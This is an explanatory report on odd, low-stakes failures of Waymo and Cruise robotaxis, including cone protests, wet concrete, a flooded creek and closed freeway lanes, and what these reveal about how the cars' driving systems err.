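# Odd low-stakes robotaxi failures and what they reveal about machine error

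## How a robotaxi drives, and what happens when it is unsure

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. A passenger orders it through a phone app, and an automated driving system, made up of sensors, software and computers, does all the driving. Two American companies, Waymo and Cruise, ran the services best known for odd behavior on the road. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, ended Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

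Waymo has grown fast since then. It had about 700 cars on the road in early 2025, according to *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, an August 2026 New York Times article reprinted by The Star. The article also reports 15 metropolitan areas and about 500,000 paid trips a week. By October 19, 2026, the fleet had 4,000 cars, and the company was planning for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

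Some robotaxis have stopped with a traffic cone on the hood, driven into wet concrete or frozen beside fire engines, mostly without hurting anyone. A failure is low-stakes if it causes delay, nuisance or minor damage but no injury. This definition depends on the outcome rather than the danger, so blocking an ambulance counts as low-stakes if the ambulance finds another way round, though the same blockage might not count on another night.

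### One trip

Before anyone can order a ride in a new area, Waymo maps it in detail, down to lane markers, curbs, stop signs and crosswalks. On the road, the system matches live sensor data against that map to find the car's exact position, because GPS, as Waymo notes, can lose signal strength. The mapped area is also part of the system's operational design domain, the places and conditions in which it is meant to drive. The term comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering document that supplies most of the field's vocabulary. *J3016* allows a domain to be limited by geography, weather, time of day and type of road. One service's domain might be the surface streets of half a city, in rain but not in snow.

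The system uses three kinds of sensor. Cameras pick up color and detail, such as the state of a traffic light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, by day or night. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works in rain, fog and snow. The sensors overlap by design. Waymo (2026) describes the lidar and radar in its newest sensor set as the backup when a camera's view is limited.

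*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens next into four steps: perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a delivery van has double-parked ahead and a cyclist is coming up behind it. Perception identifies the van and the cyclist from the sensor data and estimates each one's position and speed. Prediction estimates where each could go in the next few seconds, with the cyclist most likely to swing out around the van. Planning picks a path and a speed for the car, perhaps to hang back and then pass. Control turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking. The system repeats these steps many times a second, replacing the plan each time, so it can react quickly. But a misreading that persists can go into every new plan and keep the car stopped for a long time in front of something harmless.

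The four steps are less separate in Waymo's current software than in the textbook account. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model whose parts the company trains together. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A slower one, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire beside lanes that are physically clear, and the slower component can contribute a signal to turn around or take another route. A third component uses both outputs to predict how other road users will move and to generate possible paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks the chosen path. The cars run smaller models that Waymo derives from the large ones. A car that stops for no visible reason may have misread an object, predicted a movement that never happened, or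 produced a path that the checking layer rejected, and a bystander can't tell which.

J3016 leaves trip scheduling and the choice of destination out of the driving task. Fleet software handles them, sending a car to its next rider, to a charger or to a place to wait. Much of the resulting traffic is empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state filings that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Because fleet software chooses the destination, a robotaxi can drive flawlessly and still look absurd if there is no point in going there.

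### When the system is unsure

"Unsure" has a fairly narrow meaning here. The software attaches measures of confidence to its detections, forecasts and plans, as Tandon and colleagues explain, and when the system determines that it cannot continue safely, the car slows down or stops. It may also send a request to remote assistance, whose staff respond to the car's queries or suggest a path without steering it.

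J3016 gives the example of a car that stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

At Waymo, the assistant sees live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Most exchanges are a question and an answer. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches a construction site with oddly arranged cones, and the question is which lane they are meant to close. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. The onboard software checks that advice against current sensor data and can reject it. In Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Ryan McNamara,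 Waymo's head of operations, described a car that held back from an assistant's suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into its path.

According to the same letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and the system resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an answer arrives. Nobody watches the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This arrangement depends on the cars needing help at different times, but during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, many needed it at once.

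Public data on how often people step in is incomplete. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, and all seven refused to answer, according to its March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In California filings, Hubbard found 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. That figure presumably leaves out most of the requests that the software resolved without help, so it probably undercounts how often the cars were unsure.

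Waymo says these helpers advise and do not drive. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in autonomous vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that they are remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Waymo's description fits the definitions in J3016 better. Remote driving there means steering, braking or accelerating in real time, and Waymo's assistants do none of that in ordinary service. The nearest thing to an exception is a tool that would let a specially trained team move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

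But Koopman is right that advice can determine what a car does. Markey's office cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software could have rejected that information but didn't. So a person's mistake may be the origin of what looks like a machine error to people on the street.

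Sometimes advice does not get the car moving, or the connection drops. According to Waymo's letter, its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over. A stopped car may also start moving again by itself once the scene changes. If it doesn't, the company sends someone to drive it away or has it towed. According to Waymo's help page for riders, a roadside worker arrives within a few minutes, unlocks the doors from outside and gets into the driver's seat. The worker has to get through any traffic the stopped car is holding up.

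A car requests remote assistance only if its software detects that something is wrong. Koopman told the New York Times that the cars often do not detect that they are in trouble and so send no request. This is perhaps the most important limit on remote assistance, which can rescue a car that has stopped for an empty bag but can do little for one that drives with high confidence onto a surface it has misidentified.

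### Is a stop in traffic a safe state?

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car should reach what engineers call the minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping on the shoulder would qualify, and under the document's wording, stopping in the car's current path might too.

The reasoning behind this is that a stationary car is less likely to hit anything. Tandon and colleagues point out that this assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary car, which they usually can on a wide avenue at noon but not in front of a fire station. Kröger and Brettin (2026), discussing privately owned cars in *Automated vehicles*, write that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time and need not be safe. They also find that the rules cover entering this state at length but leaving it only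 briefly. European Union rules let a car leave it once the car's own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone, but do not specify how the car should return to traffic.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith thinks the definition is too weak. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith proposed splitting it in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given every constraint, including the shortcomings of its automated driving system. The expected condition is the state the car should reach given the constraints of the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for those shortcomings.

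Smith's examples show when the attainable condition differs from the expected one. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder, and no driver of any kind could do better than stop in the lane. The attainable and expected conditions are then the same. If a collision with a deer knocks out critical sensors instead, the car still runs and the shoulder is open, but the system can no longer detect whether the way there is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system. He does not say that such a failure always deserves blame. Under his proposal, a car that ends its trip early should at least stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the road or a mechanical fault prevents it.

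The underlying worry is circularity. Under J3016, a human must be ready to take over at level 3, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever state a given system manages to reach, then any system that can stop meets the requirement, and level 3 disappears. Smith returned to this point after the San Francisco blackout, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Robotaxi companies present their cars as level 4, but Smith argues that level 3 is arguably the better description if a car awaiting remote assistance simply pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not.

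Smith concedes that nobody can draw a clean line between the driving system and the rest of the car. It is unclear, for example, which of the two a brake actuator belongs to. The floor is also still a proposal. But it is a better yardstick than the official wording for the failures discussed here, because under it a robotaxi would have to do roughly what people expect of a driver whose car still works. Many of these failures are stoppages, in which a car with nothing mechanically wrong halts in traffic when the trip does not require it. By Smith's measure, such a stop in a live lane is a failure to reach safety, even if it looks cautious.

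### When is an error unlike a human one?

People who film a stuck robotaxi tend to call it weird, partly because any mistake looks strange when the driver's seat is empty. Three more precise questions help separate the novelty of a driverless car from the error itself.

One question is whether the thing that set off the failure would also trouble a competent driver. A robotaxi might brake to a halt because a billboard shows a photograph of a stop sign, which a person would ignore. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, had this difference in mind when he told the New York Times that some incidents are "edge cases for autonomous vehicles, but not necessarily edge cases for transportation".

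The form of an error is separate from its trigger, because a person might have trouble with the same thing and still respond differently. A human driver who meets a fallen branch, for example, probably wouldn't stop in the middle of the road and sit there for forty minutes with the hazard lights on. Trigger and form together describe an error mode, a recurring way of going wrong.

Errors also differ in spread, which is whether many drivers make the same one together. People share some bad habits, but each person learned to drive separately, so the owners of gray sedans in a city are unlikely to all turn into the same dead end on the same morning. Robotaxis in one fleet share software and a support service. When they fail in the same way because of what they share, whether at once or one after another, the failure is called correlated.

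The answers may differ for a given incident. The comparison also has to be with the errors people actually make, which researchers have catalogued at length, not with an ideal driver.

Applying the questions requires some knowledge of causes, which a video rarely provides. A cause is stated if the company or a regulator has given it, and inferred if outsiders have worked it out from footage, filings or a general understanding of how such systems behave. Otherwise it is unknown. For the robotaxi failures during the December 2025 blackout, the inferred and stated causes differed. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, but Waymo then stated that a spike in requests for confirmation had created a backlog. A stated cause usually deserves more weight because the company has logs that nobody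 else has seen, but the company also has a reputation to protect and chooses which parts of the logs to describe.

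## Stopped by a traffic cone on the hood

In July 2023, anonymous activists in San Francisco showed that anyone with a traffic cone could stop a robotaxi. They ran up to an empty Waymo or Cruise car, set a cone on its hood and left. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) opens with a scene in which the car's side lights start flashing orange and it sits still. If the plan worked, the car would stay there until someone removed the cone.

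The group, Safe Street Rebel, opposes what it calls car dominance and campaigns for cycling, walking and public transit. It timed its "Week of Cone" for a July 13 hearing at which the California Public Utilities Commission was due to decide whether both companies could expand and charge fares across the city. In its video, the group complained that the cars block buses, emergency vehicles and everyday traffic (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). TechSpot (2023) also reports objections that the companies help the police record everyone without consent and that robotaxis need streets designed for cars. In August, the commission voted three to one in the companies' favor.

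On the night of July 8, a reporter from Mission Local (2023) went out with four members of the group on bicycles. They stopped a Waymo and a Cruise car in the middle of Steiner Street, then another Cruise car a few blocks away. On their best night that week they stopped about ten, including the same Cruise car more than once. Their rules were to leave occupied cars alone and to avoid bus stops and intersections, but the dark windows made passengers hard to see, and one Waymo they tried to cone had an angry passenger inside. Company crews could arrive within ten minutes.

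Waymo called the stunt vandalism and said the group's "understanding of how AVs operate" was incorrect. Cruise said that obstructing its cars risked creating congestion. SFist (2023), a local news site that at first doubted that the trick worked, noted that neither company would confirm or deny it. A later SFist article (2023) no longer expressed doubt, after the TV station KPIX filmed cars halting with their emergency lights flashing.

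### Three explanations

NPR, whose report KQED republished, asked both companies why a cone could disable their cars, but neither answered. The available explanations are therefore all inferred, mostly by journalists who cite no source for them.

One explanation is that the cone blocks the sensors. The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* says the cone keeps the roof-mounted cameras and lidar from working properly, and Kerr (2023) said in a radio report that it "confuses the car's sensors". A cone on the hood does hide part of the road ahead from the roof sensors, but only a small part, and the sensors' fields of view overlap. Blockage explains the stop only if losing that part of the view is enough to rule out driving. It might be, since a child could be standing behind the cone.

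Alternatively, the sensors may be working well and detecting an obstacle that touches the car. Planning software generally keeps some distance between the car and solid objects, and no path can do that when the object is resting on the hood. A rule against moving while touching an obstacle would then keep the car stopped. The activists' claims fit this account. According to The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*, they said in their videos that any fairly large object would work, and recommended cones because cones were easy to find and unlikely to damage anything.

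The last explanation is that the software treats a cone right in front of the windshield as a closure of the car's own lane. A cone in the road usually marks a hazard or a closed lane, and the software may not distinguish a cone placed for that purpose from one that is merely an object. Mission Local made the broader claim that the cars treat cones as sure signs of emergencies. That is too simple, because a car that stopped for every cone could never get through roadworks, and Waymo has had the opposite problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

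Waymo's statement doesn't help to choose between them, because it leaves out which part of the activists' understanding was wrong. It can't have been the claim that a cone stops the car, since Mission Local's reporter watched it stop one. A few cheap tests on a closed track would do better. If only one explanation is at work, it predicts the following:

| Test | Blocked sensors | Obstacle touching the car | Cone read as a closure |
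|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box, as big as a cone, on the hood | Stays | Stays | Drives off |
| Flat bag on the hood, in view but hiding little of the road | Drives off | Stays | Drives off |
| Cover over a roof sensor, nothing on the hood | Stays | Drives off | Drives off |
| Cone on the road just ahead, with room to steer around it | Drives off | Drives off | Stays |

The companies could answer the question from their logs. The car's behavior after a passerby lifts the cone off would also be a clue. If it drives away at once, its detection of the cone was keeping it stopped, but if it waits for a technician, the software has probably entered a fault state that persists after the cone is gone. The news reports don't make clear which happened.

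The obstacle explanation looks the most likely for now. Waymo and Cruise developed their systems separately and both cars stopped, which suggests a shared cautious principle more than a quirk in how one company's system classified cones. But blocked sensors could also affect both cars, so this evidence only weakly favors the obstacle explanation.

Waymo has changed its software and sensors since 2023, and it is unclear whether a cone on the hood still stops its cars. Recent evidence from Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026, involves cones on the ground. A police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) describes a man who stopped in front of the cars, set cones around them "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving" and threw eggs. Waymo counted at least 30 such attacks.

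*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) gives two reasons why cones stop Waymos, first that the software interprets them as no-go zones and then that they obstruct the cameras. The second is hard to reconcile with cones standing on the road. The cars may have stopped without either effect, because the man also blocked them with his Toyota, as Stumpf points out in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. These accounts don't show whether the cones made any difference.

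### Stopping as the default

Under all three explanations, the software could not establish that driving on was safe, so the car stayed put. This is a sensible default for a single car, because the thing on the hood might instead be a person leaning on the car or part of a load that fell off a truck. Driving off with a person on the hood could kill them, while stopping for a harmless object wastes some minutes.

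Even a loose cone can do harm. In January 2026, someone in a pickup truck threw a cone into the path of a Waymo car in San Francisco, and the car hit it and needed a tow, according to a Waymo crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). A robotaxi that drove off with a cone on its hood could easily drop it under its own wheels or another vehicle's.

Teaching the cars to ignore nearby cones would also be unwise, because those cones sometimes have their usual meaning. According to Waymo's help page for riders, the company's roadside crews may work with the police to place cones around a stopped car.

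Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, said in an NPR report that KQED republished that developers make self-driving software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. He said the software therefore sometimes fails to drive normally when driving is safe. Wan had studied open-source systems, not Waymo's or Cruise's, so his explanation supports the general pattern but is only weak evidence about the cone.

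The default weighs a possible injury against the delay to one trip, but most of the delay falls on other people. According to Taylor, Cruise told Fortune that the cones had little impact on its fleet, which is believable. The two companies had about 400 cars out at night that summer, so ten stops in a night affected at most one car in 40. But even if each stop lasted only ten minutes, the ten stops blocked lanes in San Francisco for a total of an hour and forty minutes.

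The city's transit agency refused to endorse the protest for this reason, but repeated its complaint that disabled robotaxis interfere with transit and emergency response. According to CarExpert's *Activists' simple solution to stopping autonomous vehicles*, city agencies had already warned the state commission that stoppages at peak hours would probably delay far more passengers, both on the blocked line and across the system. The activists concede the same point in their rule about bus stops. The car behaves the same way on an empty side street as it does in front of a full bus, but its stop causes much disruption only when it blocks the bus.

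### What a driver would do

A taxi driver who found a cone on the hood would get out, lift it off and drive away. This takes no better eyesight or judgment than the robotaxi has. Even if the software had worked out everything correctly, including that a protester had left the cone there and that it meant nothing, the car could not have lifted it off. It could have driven with the cone in place or braked hard to throw it off, but neither is obviously better than waiting.

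So part of this failure is an inability. An error, in the ordinary sense, means choosing badly when a better choice was available. Here the best choice was to remove the cone, which the car couldn't do without hands. The companies send someone to remove it, who arrives some minutes later.

The same gap shows up when robotaxis are the obstacle, and traffic depends on people getting out of their cars to help. In April 2024, six Waymo cars blocked the way to a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco, and California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* reports that human drivers got out and moved traffic cones so they could pass. Motor1 describes a driver stuck behind two Waymos until a woman in the car behind got out and guided her between them.

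The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car*, about a man who attacked an occupied Waymo, similarly argues that a human driver is still a person and can deal with other people as one. According to Wilkins, the car got away when a crowd distracted the man and left it enough room. The car evidently drove fine but had no way to get him to move.

Inability doesn't explain everything, however. A human driver with a cone on the hood and doors that won't open would probably creep to the curb and wait there, but the two cars on Steiner Street stayed in the middle of the road. Stopping there counts as a failure of the driving system under Bryant Walker Smith's proposed floor for the minimal risk condition. How serious the failure was depends on its cause, which is unknown. Creeping to the curb might have been unsafe if the cone had blocked the sensors, but if a blanket rule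 against touching obstacles kept the cars still, the rule was too crude.

### Does a prank count as an error?

Waymo's complaint of vandalism suggests that this case may not belong in a report on machine error. Nobody accuses a taxi driver of a mistake when someone slashes the taxi's tires. The activists were looking for a way to stop the cars, and a car that stops when a stranger interferes with it is arguably doing what it should.

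Unlike slashed tires, which stop any car, a cone on the hood stops only a car with nobody in it to take the cone off. The cone also does no damage, which is why the technology site TechCrunch, according to SFist, doubted that a vandalism charge would succeed. (Denver's prosecutors took a similar view of the eggs.) The software has to deal with the cone regardless of why it is there, so one left on the hood by a careless road worker would presumably have the same effect.

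Some of the activists worked in tech and compared the protest to the "original notion of hacking". The comparison seems about right, because the protest, like a security test, found a weakness that ordinary driving rarely exposes. The stops are good evidence that the weakness existed, but they don't show how often robotaxis fail when people leave them alone, so a count of spontaneous failures should exclude them.

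### The coned lane in Chandler

Two years earlier, ordinary roadworks had led to a stranger failure, with no prankster involved. A Waymo van was carrying Joel Johnson through Chandler, Arizona, on a ride that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 347* dates to May 6, 2021. Johnson regularly filmed his Waymo rides and had taken well over a hundred. The van needed to turn right onto a four-lane road where cones closed off the right-hand lane. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture*, which goes through Johnson's video, the screen showed a planned path into the closed lane, and the van stopped.

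A Waymo employee spoke to Johnson over the van's audio system and sent a roadside crew. Then the van made the turn by itself and stopped again, partly blocking the road. Because it had moved, Waymo's support system no longer listed it as stranded, and the employee found that no crew was assigned and had to request one again. ABC 17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* recounts that after four minutes the van backed up and blocked more of the lane, so other drivers crossed a double yellow line to get around it. Construction workers cleared cones from the van's path, but it still didn't move.

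A few minutes later, the car pulled away while the employee was explaining that help was coming. It stopped at more cones further on. "You better hurry up, it's going to escape," Johnson warned, just before the car drove off again as the crew walked up. The crew finally got in and drove Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late.

Waymo said in a statement that the van detected an unusual situation and asked a remote specialist for information. The specialist's team "provided incorrect guidance", Waymo said, which made it hard for the van to resume its route. Waymo declined to elaborate when CNN asked what the guidance was. The statement also doesn't explain why the van left just as the crew reached it.

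The van may have set off whenever its software found a usable path, because it had no instruction to wait for the crew. Headline writers described the van as fleeing and evading capture, but the timing could have been coincidence, or perhaps the crew's arrival changed the scene around the van. This explanation is an inference that fits the video, and it doesn't account for why the van sat for minutes after the workers had cleared the way.

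Vice said a human driver could easily handle the closed lane. Unlike the car with a cone on its hood, the Chandler van didn't need anyone to get out and lift anything. It only had to turn into the open lane, which it eventually did. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, people handle an untidy row of cones by slowing down, looking at the overall pattern and watching what the cars ahead do. The van's software had trouble with this and requested help, but the guidance it received was wrong, so the misjudgment was partly human.

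Noah Goodall, a University of Virginia scientist who watched the footage for CNN, found the van's first mistake understandable and its third "jaw-dropping". The later mistakes had less to do with cones than with poor coordination among the software, the remote staff and the crew on the road. Smith, who also commented for CNN, was surprised that nobody had ordered the van to stay where it was until the crew could take over. Waymo said it had since improved its "operational process" but did not say how.

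## Wet concrete, flood water and other misread roads

The Chandler van stopped for cones it could have driven around. On August 15, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco made the opposite mistake and drove into a coned-off stretch of Golden Gate Avenue, between Fillmore and Steiner, where the concrete was still wet. The car, a driverless Chevrolet Bolt, went only a short way before its front wheels sank and it got stuck, according to Mihalascu (2023), in *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*.

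Cones marked off the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block, according to Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023). Paul Harvey, a San Francisco resident who photographed the car, found no passengers in it and later saw people pulling it out. Harvey told the news site SFGATE that the car had mistaken the concrete for a road.

Cruise confirmed the incident on X, writing, "One of our AVs drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete." It added that it had recovered the car and was in touch with the city. Gizmodo's *Self-Driving Car in San Francisco Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete* reports that Cruise also confirmed the retrieval by email. Neither statement gives a cause, and "stopped" is ambiguous. The software may have halted the car when its wheels began to slip, or the concrete may have held it.

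At least two things went wrong, possibly for different reasons. The car entered a block it should have stayed out of, then drove onto a surface that could not carry it. It may have entered through a gap in the cones, or the software may have missed or misread a worker's flag, but the cause is not publicly known. Harvey's guess about the surface is also an outsider's inference, though it fits how such software generally works.

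People also occasionally drive into wet concrete, though nobody seems to count how often. They have usually overlooked the barriers or gone around them. A driver who is watching the road can tell from the crew, with its flags and tools, that the street is closed, and hardly needs to assess the surface.

### How software judges that ground is drivable

Neither Cruise nor Waymo has published the exact tests its cars use to assess the ground. The methods below are common in the field, but applying them to concrete and flood water is an inference.

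Software usually checks the shape of the ground first. A lidar scan produces a cloud of points, each with a position and a height. The software divides the ground ahead into small cells and compares the heights of neighboring cells. If two cells are a distance *d* apart and differ in height by *h*, the slope between them is *h/d*. A 15-centimeter curb between cells 20 centimeters apart gives a slope of 0.75, which is far steeper than any street, so the software marks an edge there. A fresh concrete slab two centimeters higher than the old pavement gives a slope of 0.1 over the same distance, which is gentler than many San Francisco hills. Workers also smooth the slab flat, which makes it easier for the slab to pass as drivable ground.

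The software treats anything that rises above the ground as a possible obstacle and compares its height with what the car can safely drive over. This is why an empty bag can stop a car. Wet concrete lies flat, so this check doesn't flag it as an obstacle.

Cameras also record how a surface looks. A neural network trained on pictures that people have labeled sorts each patch of the image into categories such as road and sidewalk. It can tell gray asphalt from green grass even where both are flat. But fresh concrete looks much like hardened concrete, only darker, and it probably appears in very few training pictures.

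The stored map also matters. If it shows a lane on Golden Gate Avenue, that is good evidence of a drivable surface on nearly every day of the year. On the day of the pour, it would have been misleading unless someone had entered the closure.

Cones, tape, signs and flags can put ordinary pavement off limits, so the software has to recognize what their arrangement means. A gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car even though the row of cones marks the area as closed.

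Water is harder to judge than concrete. A still pool is about the flattest surface a street can have, and when a pulse from a roof lidar hits it far ahead at a shallow angle, most of the light reflects away from the car. Some of it may then bounce off a building and come back late, creating false points below the road. Software can't simply treat missing points as a hole, because wet asphalt also causes them, and a car that stopped for all of them would be useless in the rain.

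None of the sensors directly measures how deep the water is or how much weight the ground will bear. But a car can sometimes calculate the depth if its map includes the height of the road. Still water is level, so the line where it meets dry pavement gives the height of the whole surface. If that line is 200.5 meters above sea level and the lowest mapped point of the road is at 199.9, the water there is 60 centimeters deep, enough to float many cars. The method would be less reliable in a fast current, and it would not detect that the flood had washed the road away. It is unknown whether Waymo's cars use this method.

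The table sets out what each kind of evidence would probably indicate in the cases discussed here.

| Evidence | Fresh concrete | Still flood water | Closed freeway lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Flat | Flat, with many missing lidar points | Flat |
| Height | Nothing standing up | Nothing standing up | Clear between the cones |
| Appearance | Like hardened concrete | Reflections of sky and buildings | Ordinary pavement |
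| Map | Lane | Lane | Lane, unless someone has entered the closure |
| Barriers | Cones, flags, workers | Often none | Cones, signs, sometimes workers |

Whether a car avoids the concrete or the freeway lane depends almost entirely on the barriers. Flood water often has none, so the car has to rely on how the water looks and what it can infer about the depth.

### The car in Salado Creek

On April 20, 2026, heavy rain flooded a road in San Antonio, Texas, and an empty Waymo drove into the water. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Nobody was hurt. The car was recovered four days later along a trail near Pletz County Park, according to EVwire, citing the San Antonio Express-News. Earlier that month, another empty Waymo had needed rescuing after entering high water elsewhere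 in the city.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected flood water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The stated defect is that on higher-speed roads, the cars may slow down for such a lane but not stop. The car had therefore perceived the hazard at least roughly and failed in choosing what to do next, although an onlooker might assume it had mistaken the water for a road.

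The report leaves the field for the cause blank, so the reason for slowing rather than stopping can only be inferred. The road had a 40 mph speed limit, where a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, and most water on roads is shallow. Slowing down would therefore be a reasonable compromise for a large puddle. This might also explain why Waymo limits the defect to faster roads, where stopping is more dangerous. The compromise does not work for a flood, because driving slowly reduces splashing and skidding but not the depth of the water or the force of the current.

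A car with a cone on its hood stayed put, but the car in San Antonio kept going after its software detected a possible danger ahead. Robotaxis evidently don't stop in every case of uncertainty. The response depends on the source of the uncertainty, and apparently also on the speed of the road.

As an interim remedy, Waymo began adding weather restrictions and changing its maps on the day of the accident so that the cars would avoid faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo also suspended service in San Antonio for a time. NHTSA noted in a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy. The interim remedy was quick and probably effective, but it depends on someone identifying the dangerous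 road before a car gets there, so it could miss a road that has never flooded before.

Human drivers often make this mistake, and the results are often much worse. The National Weather Service attributes more than half of flood drownings in the United States to people driving into flood water. In June 2025, a flash flood in San Antonio swept more than a dozen vehicles off a road, and 13 people died across the city. Some of those drivers may have been caught by rising water rather than choosing to enter it. But a driver who enters a flooded dip has often seen the water, slowed down and misjudged the depth. The Waymo did much the same, so this is one of the most humanlike errors on record for a robotaxi.

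The human and machine errors differ mostly in their circumstances. A driver may be anxious to get home or may follow the car ahead, while the empty Waymo had no passenger in a hurry. A driver can also feel the car begin to float and try to back out, though by then it may be too late. One driver's misjudgment also doesn't extend to other drivers, whereas Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled systems had the defect, so any of its cars might have done the same on a similar road.

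### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA in June 2026 and amended in July. The total may be higher because Waymo also refers to "other events" without describing them.

The first six entries into construction zones were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into work zones the road authority had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. Advance notice could presumably have prevented these entries, because a car with the closure in its map doesn't need to read the sign.

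The other seven incidents all happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Each car was traveling next to a closed lane and drove between the cones into it while construction was under way. Waymo describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both.

These are different mistakes. If the software failed to recognize the zone, it would have treated the closed lane as an empty lane with some objects beside it. If it gave the wrong priority to other hazards, it may have recognized the cones correctly. Suppose a car ahead brakes hard. The planning software rates staying behind that car as worse than slipping between two cones, so it chooses the gap. Once inside, the car has a clear lane, and the software is unlikely to steer it back out. A car can therefore take an absurd path without misperceiving anything.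 Waymo hasn't said which hazards were involved, so the braking car is only an illustration, but the mechanism matches the company's wording.

The software update addressed each of these problems. It improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be inside one. Waymo separately expanded what remote assistance could do for a car in a construction zone, which suggests that staff previously had limited means of getting a car out.

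In a post quoted by SFist (2026), a passenger named Slade described feeling "utterly helpless" and concluded that the cars "are not ready for highways". According to the article, Slade's second video showed that a remote operator had taken over before the car went wrong. "Taken over" is probably loose wording for remote assistance. But if the company's staff were already in contact with the car, their advice might have contributed to the failure, and the recall report doesn't address that possibility.

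Waymo said at the time that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have passed through about 380,000 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, so 13 entries would be roughly one in 29,000. That ratio probably understates the risk at freeway closures, because Waymo's figure presumably includes roadworks on city streets, which are far more common and which the recall doesn't cover. And 12 of the 13 entries fell on just two days, which suggests that the cars handled most closures correctly but repeatedly failed at a few layouts. Crews working behind those layouts would have faced a higher risk than the average.

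Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29, but the update did not stop the cars from entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. We can't tell from these counts whether the update helped, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the number of freeway miles in each period isn't public.

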